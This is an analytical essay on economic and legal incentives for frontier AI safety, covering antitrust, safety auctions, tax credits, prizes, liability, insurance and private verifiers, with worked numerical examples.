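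Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that limit competition. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public. By that reasoning, companies couldn't defend an agreement that harms competition just by showing that it made AI safer.

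The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. A letter would help with shared safety tests or a common format for disclosures. But it doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would be weak protection for an agreement to cap research.

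Disclosures also carry some antitrust risk, because rivals that regularly exchange sensitive information can use it to coordinate. Congress could remove most of the risk by requiring the disclosures and setting the cap itself. Each company would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The subscribers in *Buist* say they do not object to companies asking for such a law.

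## Rewarding developers that exceed the minimum

A fine or a cap can stop a company from doing too little, but it gives the company no reason to do more once it complies. Suppose a developer must spend $50 million to bring its model up to a safety floor and expects to earn $100 million from releasing it. Spending $60 million instead would cut its profit from $50 million to $40 million, because the regulator doesn't reward the extra safety. Customers may pay extra for some kinds of safety, but seldom for protection against harm to other people.

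### An auction for safety

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a reward on top of the floor:

1. The regulator sets a minimum and announces a reward, such as a tax credit or a faster review.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then submits it.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and clears the rest for release.
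4. It pairs the cleared models at random, and the safer model in each pair wins the reward.

Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their money back. Let $b$ be what a firm spends on safety, $p$ the cost of reaching the minimum, $d$ what releasing the model is worth to the firm, and $r$ what the reward is worth to it. The firm's payoff is

$$u = \begin{cases} -b & \text{if } b < p \\ d - b & \text{if } b \ge p \text{ and its rival's model is safer} \\ d + r - b & \text{if } b \ge p \text{ and its own model is safer} \end{cases}$$

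Each firm knows what the reward is worth to itself, but knows only the range of values that rivals might put on it. If $F(r)$ is the chance that a rival values the reward at less than $r$, the firm's best choice is

$$b^{*} = p + r\,F(r) - \int_0^{r} F(z)\,dz$$

The terms after $p$ have a positive sum for any firm that values the reward, so every firm that enters exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the minimum costs $50 million, and each firm's value for the reward is equally likely to be anything from zero to $40 million. A firm that values the reward at $r$ million dollars then spends $r^2/80$ million dollars more than the minimum.

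| $ million | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of releasing the model | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the reward | 40 | 20 |
| Spending on safety | 70 | 55 |
| Chance of winning before the rival is known | 100% | 50% |
| Expected profit | 70 | 55 |
| Profit once A wins | 70 | 45 |
| Profit with a minimum and no reward | 50 | 50 |

Firm B ends up $5 million worse off than under a plain minimum, but it was right to try to win. Spending $60 million would have raised its chance of winning to 71% but reduced its expected profit to about $54 million.

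The reward can also bring in firms that would otherwise stay out. If releasing B's model were worth only $48 million, B would lose $2 million by meeting a minimum that carried no reward, but would expect to make $3 million with the auction.

On average, two firms in this example spend an extra $13 million between them to compete for a reward worth $27 million to the winner. If both firms know that the reward is worth the same to each of them, as it might be with cash, competition instead pushes their combined extra spending up to the full value of the reward, on average. That buys more safety, but neither firm expects to gain from the contest, so the reward no longer draws in firms that would otherwise have stayed out.

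### Where the 20% and 15% come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a minimum alone. These figures come from simulated firms whose values they drew at random from two standard distributions. They also ran 100,000 simulated contests to check that a firm earns less if it departs from the formula.

The gains depend on how expensive the minimum is. With evenly spread values, the formula gives about 19% extra spending when the minimum costs a quarter of the most any firm could gain from release and reward together, and 12% when it costs half of that amount. Participation hardly changes when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive.

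The simulated rewards were also large, averaging about a third of what releasing the model was worth. For a model worth $3 billion to Google, one of the paper's examples, that proportion would mean a $1 billion reward. Another example, a $10,000 tax credit, would make no difference to a frontier developer. A faster review might make a difference, since a developer that loses €50 million for each week of delay would value an eight-week head start at €400 million. But a regulator can only offer this if developers need its approval before release.

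In their paper's only experiment with real models, Bornstein and colleagues tested the assumption that safer models cost more. They trained image classifiers on data in which the share of minority faces ranged from 5% to 50%. A measure of unequal errors between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4 as that share rose. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, where the added expense comes from collecting more data.

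No regulator appears to have run such an auction. Random pairing could be unfair, because the firm with the second-safest model wins nothing if it is paired with the firm with the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest paying by rank instead, so that the middle-ranked firm gets half the reward. Collusion may be harder to fix, because there are so few frontier developers that they could agree to do the minimum and take turns winning.

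### The political case for rewards

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards can succeed in the United States where mandates lack support. Federal policymakers worry that restrictions would help China, but a reward such as a tax credit doesn't slow American companies down, and senators can support it without voting to restrict them. Arbel adds that nobody yet knows exactly what a good mandate should require. Rewards could pay for the research needed to write later rules, and courts could treat the resulting practices as the standard of reasonable care.

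When Arbel wrote in April 2026, California and New York had already passed mandates. An open letter from AI employees that summer increased interest in mandatory limits. Rewards need political support too, because taxpayers usually pay for them. The argument for rewards is strongest for work that legislators couldn't specify in advance, such as finding a better way to detect deception.

Arbel's main example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let competitors use it, and built a reputation for safety. Three years earlier, Ford had offered seat belts for $9 and gained little from it. A reputation for safety may earn an AI developer less than it earned Volvo, because a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people other than the developer's customers, while a seat belt protects the person who buys the car.

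Governments and others could offer several kinds of reward:

| Reward | What someone has to measure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for developers | Spending on safety research | Taxpayers |
| Tax credit for buyers | Whether a product is certified as safe | Taxpayers |
| Prize | The quality of a finished piece of work | A government, charity or company |
| Advance purchase commitment | Whether a product meets a specification | The buyer, if someone delivers |
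| Procurement preference | The safety of competing bids | The agency, through higher prices |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders find | Usually the developer |
| Public computing power | The merit of a proposed project | Taxpayers |

### Tax credits and spending that would have happened anyway

The most developed American proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). Developers would receive a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment and fairness, if they spent more than in the previous year, published their findings and maintained a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group wanted Republicans to include it in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress does not appear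 to have adopted it, so there are no results to judge.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The developer receives a $10 million credit, but Haykel then describes the credit as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal rate, that exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. A credit that directly reduced its tax bill would save it the full $10 million.

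The larger design problem is that the credit covers all of the $40 million. Suppose the developer spent $38 million last year and would have spent $39 million this year without a credit. The government would pay $10 million for $1 million of additional research. A developer could also collect the credit without spending more over time. If it alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it would get $12.5 million every second year, while a developer that spent $40 million every year would never qualify.

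The usual remedy is to pay only for the increase. The general federal research credit has rewarded only spending above a historical benchmark since 1981, according to *Bad breaks*, a brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. In the example, a 25% credit on the $2 million increase would cost $500,000. But if the benchmark is last year's spending, a developer that spends more this year makes next year's credit harder to earn. A fixed benchmark avoids this but goes out of date, and a developer that grew tenfold would collect the credit on nearly all its spending.

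A related objection is that rich companies don't need help paying for safety research. Arbel replies that the money would change how they divide their budgets. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave already wealthy drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. This is good evidence that rewards can redirect research, though the act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the new drugs can't all be attributed to the credit. Regulators could also tell whether a drug worked, whereas AI safety research has no equivalent test, as TaxProf Blog notes in a review of an early draft of Arbel's work with Mirit Eyal-Cohen.

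### Relabeling ordinary work as safety

A credit also gives a developer a reason to call more of its work safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a company could double its reported safety spending by relabeling 1% of its capability research.

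Companies relabel other expenses as research to claim ordinary research credits. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that cut a company's taxes once its research spending passed a set level, and estimates that 24.2% of the reported research spending was relabeled. If a quarter of reported safety spending were relabeled, a 25% credit would cost the government 33 cents for each dollar of real safety research.

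Chen and colleagues found that modest benefits to other firms would justify the program. They also found that when relabeling is common, a reward for passing a set level works better than a credit on every unit of spending. So although such a reward is a poor way to encourage extra safety, it may be a better way than a per-unit credit to pay for research that is hard to verify.

A company could relabel its existing research as safety work and collect the credit without changing anything it does. Arbel argues that scheming to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational because AI companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, but this simpler form of relabeling requires no diversion. Requiring companies to publish the research is a better defense, because outsiders can then judge whether it is about safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take back tax benefits from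 unsafe developers. That threat helps only if someone discovers the fault and can connect it to the company's claims, and tax officials may lack the expertise to do that.

If the government gives a credit to buyers, it doesn't have to judge developers' research budgets. Arbel suggests that businesses could receive, for example, a 10% credit on tokens from certified AI systems, much as governments have subsidized efficient appliances. Foreign developers would have to meet the same standard to compete. But if customers already spent $10 billion a year on a model that met the standard, the government would pay $1 billion a year even if the credit changed no one's behavior.

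### Prizes, purchases and bounties

Prizes pay only for finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *SafeBench* competition offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI risks and awarded three first prizes of $50,000. Sums of this size matter to a university researcher, but a frontier developer wouldn't reorganize its work for them. *AI safety prizes* points out that a prize may also reward something its winner would have done anyway. A sponsor can make this less likely by announcing a specific, unsolved problem well before the deadline.

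Grants pay before the work is done, so they suit researchers who can't afford to wait. UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, charities and companies including Anthropic. A US House bill, which went to committee in December 2025, would have the National Academy of Sciences fund research on safe AI, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

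Awards can work without cash. Arbel cites the Baldrige award for quality management, which carries no money. One study estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Another precedent is a federal program that recognizes safe workplaces, whose injury rates are about half the industry average. Neither figure isolates the effect of recognition, since well-run companies are more likely to apply.

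With an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. It could commit $200 million to buying a monitoring tool that catches 99% of planted failures, and pay nothing if nobody builds one. Donors made such a commitment, worth $1.5 billion, for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009, and manufacturers later supplied poor countries on a large scale. But those vaccines were already close to ready, so the money probably helped production more than invention. Arbel cites the American government's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines as another model. For AI safety, it is hard to write a specification that will still be useful by the time a developer meets it.

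Governments can also favor safer products when they buy AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling advanced models to the US government (Miller, 2026, *Advocacy Group Calls for AI Safety Reviews Before Government Sales*). This would set another minimum, so to reward developers that exceed it, an agency would have to give credit for extra safety when it compares bids. Suppose it values each point on a safety test at $500,000. A bid of $110 million with a score of 90 then beats a bid of $100 million with a score of 60, because the agency pays $10 million more for 30 points it values at $15 million. This incentive matters most to developers that sell a lot to governments. An agency that wanted fewer safeguards could use its buying power to get them.

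Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. An OpenAI contest to find faults in one of its open-weight models drew more than 600 entries, according to a participant, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. This suggests that people will look for flaws if someone pays them, though the number of entries doesn't show how many faults OpenAI fixed. A regulator that wanted to reward developers for running bounties could base the reward on how much they pay and how quickly they fix the flaws people find. It shouldn't reward a low number of reported flaws, because a developer could achieve that by offering tiny bounties.

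### Computing power as a reward

When chips are scarce, access to them may be worth more to a developer than cash. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses how governments could steer public computing power toward projects that reduce risks, such as defenses against cyberattacks. It also calls allocation "a blunt tool" because officials have to judge in advance which projects will be beneficial.

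Qian and colleagues report that Chinese cities already subsidize computing, with Beijing allocating 100 million RMB a year and Shenzhen 500 million RMB to cover up to half of a company's computing costs. In their model, such subsidies always benefit consumers but justify their cost only when firms' own costs are low enough. Qian and colleagues don't describe either program as depending on safety, so the programs aren't evidence that computing power works as a safety reward.

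When a government rewards a developer with computing power for safety research, it can also free up the developer's own chips for other work. If the developer was already using 3,000 chips for safety research and the government supplies another 3,000, the developer can move its own to capability research. The amount of safety research stays the same while the developer's capabilities advance faster. To prevent this, the government would have to require the developer to keep using as many of its own chips for safety research as before, and auditors would have to check how it used them.

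Some models suggest that helping careful developers move faster could still be worthwhile. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that, in a simplified model of an AI race, rewarding a safe competitor with extra speed encourages safe behavior under some conditions. The reward also avoids a problem with penalties, which can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low.

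### Favoring large developers

Many of these rewards favor companies that are already ahead. A tax credit is worth nothing to a start-up with no tax bill unless the government makes it refundable or lets the start-up sell it, both of which Haykel suggests. In the auction, the firm with the most to gain from the reward spends the most and wins. A government could hold separate contests for large and small developers, but then a small developer might win with a model that is less safe than a losing model from a large developer.

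Subsidizing the more productive developer may sometimes be safer than subsidizing the weaker one. Jensen and colleagues find that this is true when more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, because helping the weaker developer would narrow the gap and encourage both to neglect safety. When there is little conflict between performance and safety, the weaker developer is the better choice. Their model leaves out what customers lose when one company dominates a market, and a regulator would have to guess which case applies. The subsidy may also need to go to companies further down the supply chain, since in Tsoy's model it works only if it reaches those doing the additional safety work.

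### Paying for scores instead of safety

In the auction's mathematics, more spending always produces a safer model, and the regulator can see which of two models is safer. A real regulator would see only test scores, which developers can game. Suppose Firm B could outscore Firm A by spending $2 million on training its model for the test. It would spend $52 million in total and win the $20 million reward with a less safe model than it would otherwise have built. Firm A would then have a reason to do the same. Developers have more reason to keep gaming a test in a contest than under a pass mark, because passing isn't enough if a rival scores higher.

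Bornstein and colleagues leave the evaluation method to future work, but suggest giving the regulator access to the model or its weights, backed by audits and legal action against dishonest developers. A regulator could also hold back part of the reward for a year, as with Singh and colleagues' licenses.

Safety scores can be misleading even when no developer games the tests. Arbel notes that results on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. A contest based on those tests would tend to pay the developer with the most capable model for progress it would have made anyway. Comparing each model only with others of similar capability would help, but the regulator would need enough similar models, and at the frontier there may be only two or three.

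## Making developers pay for harm through liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Liability also doesn't require a regulator to judge a model's safety before it causes harm, as rewarding safer models does.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, even if the seller was careful. But when the alleged defect is in the design, American courts often consider whether a safer design was practical, which is much like asking whether the seller took reasonable care.

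Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, and a developer can make it less likely by spending more on prevention. The figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on prevention | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 | 70 |
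| 40 | 2% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 1% | 10 | 90 | 80 |

Spending $40 million on prevention is best for society because it minimizes the total of prevention costs and expected harm. A strictly liable developer pays for both, so it chooses that level. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts treat $40 million as reasonable care, since a developer that spends this much owes nothing. Under that rule, victims bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm.

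If victims recovered only half of their losses, the strictly liable developer would do best by spending $20 million, for a total cost of $45 million. Under negligence, it would still spend $40 million to avoid owing anything. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know what reasonable care is, and they have little basis for judging that for frontier AI.

Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to limit how widely it releases a risky model. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, however many there are.

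The EU updated its product liability law in 2024 to cover software and AI systems. But the European Commission formally withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in July 2025, as Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so a British victim has to prove negligence, and the AI industry has no settled standard of care.

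### Whether the developer or the user pays

In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

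This approach doesn't require Congress to pass a new law. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Courts could take years to clarify that standard, which is too late to help a developer deciding today whether to delay a release.

Precedents also don't settle whether the developer or the user should pay. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes how a company whose AI agent sends money to a fraudster may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the company set the agent up badly. Economists generally recommend that the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay for it. That would usually be the developer if the model had a hidden flaw, and the user if the user gave the agent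 access to accounts it didn't need, but many accidents will involve both problems.

Contracts already shift much of the cost of harm onto customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other developers have similar terms. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost a $5 million lawsuit over the model's mistake could recover at most 4% of its loss. Developers protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation. These contracts can't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer directly, but if the outsider sues the customer instead, the developer may pay very little, even though it is best able to fix the model.

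### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company is *judgment-proof* when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, so the prospect of paying doesn't fully deter it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but a developer worth $800 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $80 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would cost less than the expected harm.

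The gap is wider for smaller companies. A start-up worth $10 billion would face an expected loss of $1 million from the same model. The chance of a government bailout would reduce a developer's expected loss further.

Most harms are much smaller than this. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. If a frontier developer took too little care to prevent harms of that size, the main reason would be that it might win in court or never be sued.

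The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in cases that came close to catastrophe. In the example, the $800 billion developer leaves $420 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same carelessness also carries a 1% chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. If a court added

$$\frac{\$420\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$42\text{ billion}$$

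in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer could afford to pay, and its expected costs would rise by exactly the missing $420 million.

The court would have to estimate both probabilities, and the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident were also a one-in-10,000 event, the award would have to be $4.2 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay either. An award of $42 billion would be 840 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the harm would be constitutional. Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses.

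Another proposal would make frontier developers jointly responsible for what one of them can't pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would provide more money for victims and encourage the companies to monitor one another. If five developers were each worth $800 billion, victims could recover up to $4 trillion. The developer at fault would still face an expected loss of $80 million, so its own incentive wouldn't change. But its rivals would together face an expected loss of $320 million from its carelessness, giving them a strong reason to check its work.

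Governments could also pay for the largest losses. American nuclear plants have had such an arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the federal government acts as a backstop. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three similar layers for frontier AI. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by insurers, AI researchers and others suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

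A government backstop compensates victims but doesn't make a developer more careful unless the government charges the developer for it. In the example, the charge would be $420 million. It would have to fall when the developer reduced the risk, because if every developer paid the same, none would gain from being safer.

In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil also favors compulsory insurance because it would give an insurer a financial reason to judge a developer's safety accurately. For the largest developers, this scrutiny would matter more than the insurer's money to pay for harm. Cover of $30 billion would quadruple what a start-up worth $10 billion could pay, but add less than 4% to what a developer worth $800 billion could pay.

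### How insurance can reward safety

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer that wants to limit its losses can

- charge safer customers lower premiums
- leave the first part of any loss, called the deductible, to the customer
- require certain controls before it provides cover
- inspect the customer and refuse claims if it broke the terms
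- exclude some kinds of loss altogether

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures do more good than moral hazard does damage.

Suppose an accident would cost a developer $500 million, and a security control would cut the chance of one from 4% a year to 1%. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium for full cover would be $20 million without the control and $5 million with it, so the developer would pay up to $15 million a year for the control. Basing premiums on measured safety in this way gives the developer an incentive every year, even when no accident happens.

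If the insurer couldn't tell who had the control, and half its customers did, it would have to charge everyone $12.5 million. Having the control would then no longer lower a developer's premium. Careful developers might stop buying insurance at that price, leaving the insurer with riskier customers and forcing it to charge more. A deductible would restore some of the incentive, since a developer that had to pay the first $100 million itself would gain $3 million a year from the control even if the insurer never saw it.

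A few insurers already work this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, covers AI agents only if they meet its safety standard, and outside testers check the agents every quarter. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) notes that smaller AI vendors buy insurance to win business customers, so they have to adopt the safeguards their insurers require. These policies are small, with specialist cover reaching at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

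### Why insurers are pulling back

Most large insurers are instead moving to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Allen reports that American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. An exclusion this broad removes moral hazard, but it gives the customer no discount for being careful.

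Insurers may not have used these exclusions. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. How widely insurers adopt them may not be clear until policies come up for renewal, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about AI insurance to prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims.

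Allen argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a small firm whose customers demand proof of insurance, but it clearly isn't true of frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks while facing claims worth billions, and it kept releasing models. A withdrawal of insurance would therefore mostly restrain downstream firms. (The nonprofit Fathom funded Allen's paper, which recommends a licensing scheme for AI auditors that Fathom developed.)

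Insurers have good reasons for caution. They set premiums from past claims, and AI claims have been few and have varied widely in size. A false statement by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while a company suing Google over its AI search summaries wants $110 million. Models also change so fast that old claims may be of little use for predicting the next year's. Insurers often don't know which models their customers use or what for. The insurance broker Gallagher Re found that when a developer restricts access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, insurers can't judge what it can do.

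Correlated losses are a harder problem for insurers than missing data. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of having to pay more than $250 million is below one in 10,000. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. To cover that, it would need 40 times as much money in reserve, and its customers would have to pay for the larger reserve.

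Competition also makes it hard for insurers to act as regulators. If three insurers estimate a developer's expected annual losses at $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, and each charges what it estimates, the developer will probably choose the first. If the true figure is $10 million, that insurer loses $2 million a year on average, and the developer pays too little for its risk. An insurer that requires expensive controls can also lose customers to one that doesn't.

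### Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from a state fund that didn't charge more for leak-prone tanks. After the state ended the fund, tank owners turned to private insurers, who did charge more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks sooner. AI catastrophes would be harder to insure this way, because insurers can't assess the risk as easily as they can find out a tank's age and design, and because catastrophes, unlike leaks, aren't common enough to price.

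Evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that as more drivers bought insurance, more people died on the roads, which it attributes to moral hazard. Trout and colleagues emphasize the joint work of car insurers, who in 1959 founded an institute that went on to rate cars in crash tests and lobby for airbags. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but the institute existed for less than half of that time, and better roads, medicine and government rules also saved lives.

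Both findings could be true, since insurance can make individual drivers less careful while insurers' research makes cars safer. For AI, this suggests that insurers might do more good by paying for shared tests than by selling more cover.

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent. It mostly failed to make companies more secure, according to a study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, summarized by CSIS. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, required little security and seldom enforced their requirements. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff extend their skepticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They want regulators to require standardized reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect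 the data.

Nuclear power is a more hopeful case. The blogger aashishreddy describes how American nuclear insurers formed a pool and employed engineers to prevent losses. Because every operator might have to pay for another's accident, operators also had reason to watch one another, which partly explains why they set up their own safety institute. The federal government regulated the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much insurance contributed to their safety record.

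### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. With the developers' own money at risk, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that ordinary liability isn't enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

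Suppose five developers own equal shares of a mutual insurer, and one causes a $5 billion accident that the insurer covers in full. Each developer loses $1 billion. The one at fault pays a fifth of what it would have paid without insurance, so by itself the mutual makes that developer less careful. The other four lose $4 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to inspect it, charge it more or expel it. The mutual reduces risk only if they can do those things.

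A mutual could also have a stronger incentive to fund safety research. When several insurers compete, one that pays for research also helps its rivals' customers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that a single insurer covering many developers gains more from funding it. A monopoly would also end price competition, though it might then have less reason to keep its costs down.

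Trout doesn't expect developers to set up a specialized insurer on their own. His earlier work recommended a law requiring them to insure against catastrophic risks only. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. A captive brings in no outside inspector, and any money it pays out comes from its owner. Compulsory insurance would also make expulsion by the insurer a serious threat. In shipping, a tanker owner that loses its liability insurance also loses its business, because most major oil ports turn away tankers without it.

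Five members would be a very small pool, and all of them compete with one another. A developer might refuse to show rivals its trade secrets, or members might inspect each other leniently because each expects to be inspected next. Closer cooperation could also bring more antitrust lawsuits.

All three proponents have a business interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, where Kvist is chief executive and Trout is a research fellow. The company had raised $15 million by July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and it develops the standards, audits and risk models that a mutual would need. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, a likely member of the mutual.

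A mutual may still be too small for the largest risks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists mutuals alongside government backstops and catastrophe bonds. A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest, but they lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers toward tougher safety standards. If investors accepted two percentage points less interest from a safer developer, that developer would save $20 million a year on a $1 billion bond. But investors would lack data, as insurers do, and the bond would have to define an AI disaster precisely enough to prevent years of litigation over whether one had occurred.

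### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers faced a similar lack of data on terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The American government agreed to share extreme losses with them, and since 2016 it has also run an annual exercise to estimate what future attacks might cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same for AI. The terrorism exercise works as follows:

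1. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail.
2. Insurers estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims.
3. They work out how much they would pay and how much would fall on the government.
4. An outside firm combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, led to estimated losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

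Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes, which would make it harder to estimate than a single attack. But they argue that many of the effects, such as those of a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, would resemble events insurers already study. They also expect underwriting to draw attention away from the least plausible disasters.

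That last benefit seems doubtful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate only what it would cost. A $240 billion disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in a year would justify a total premium of $24 million. If the chance were one in 100, the premium would be $2.4 billion. An AI version of the exercise could help a government decide how much insurance to require. But an insurer would also need to know how much a developer's safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster before it could reward a safer developer with a lower premium.

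## Giving legal protection to developers certified by private verifiers

A safe harbour could partly settle in advance how careful a frontier developer has to be, which courts usually decide only after someone is hurt. The government approves private verifiers to check developers against a safety standard. A developer that volunteers to be checked and passes gains some protection if it is sued. American bills usually call the verifiers independent verification organizations.

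### From a compulsory market to a voluntary bargain

The idea began without any legal protection. In a 2019 preprint, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government has licensed. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, update the proposal. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.) They give the example of testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon:

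1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts licenses testing companies whose methods give high confidence that a model is safe in this respect.
3. Each developer compares the licensed companies on price and efficiency, and hires one.
4. The experts keep re-evaluating the testing companies and can revoke the license of any that fall short.

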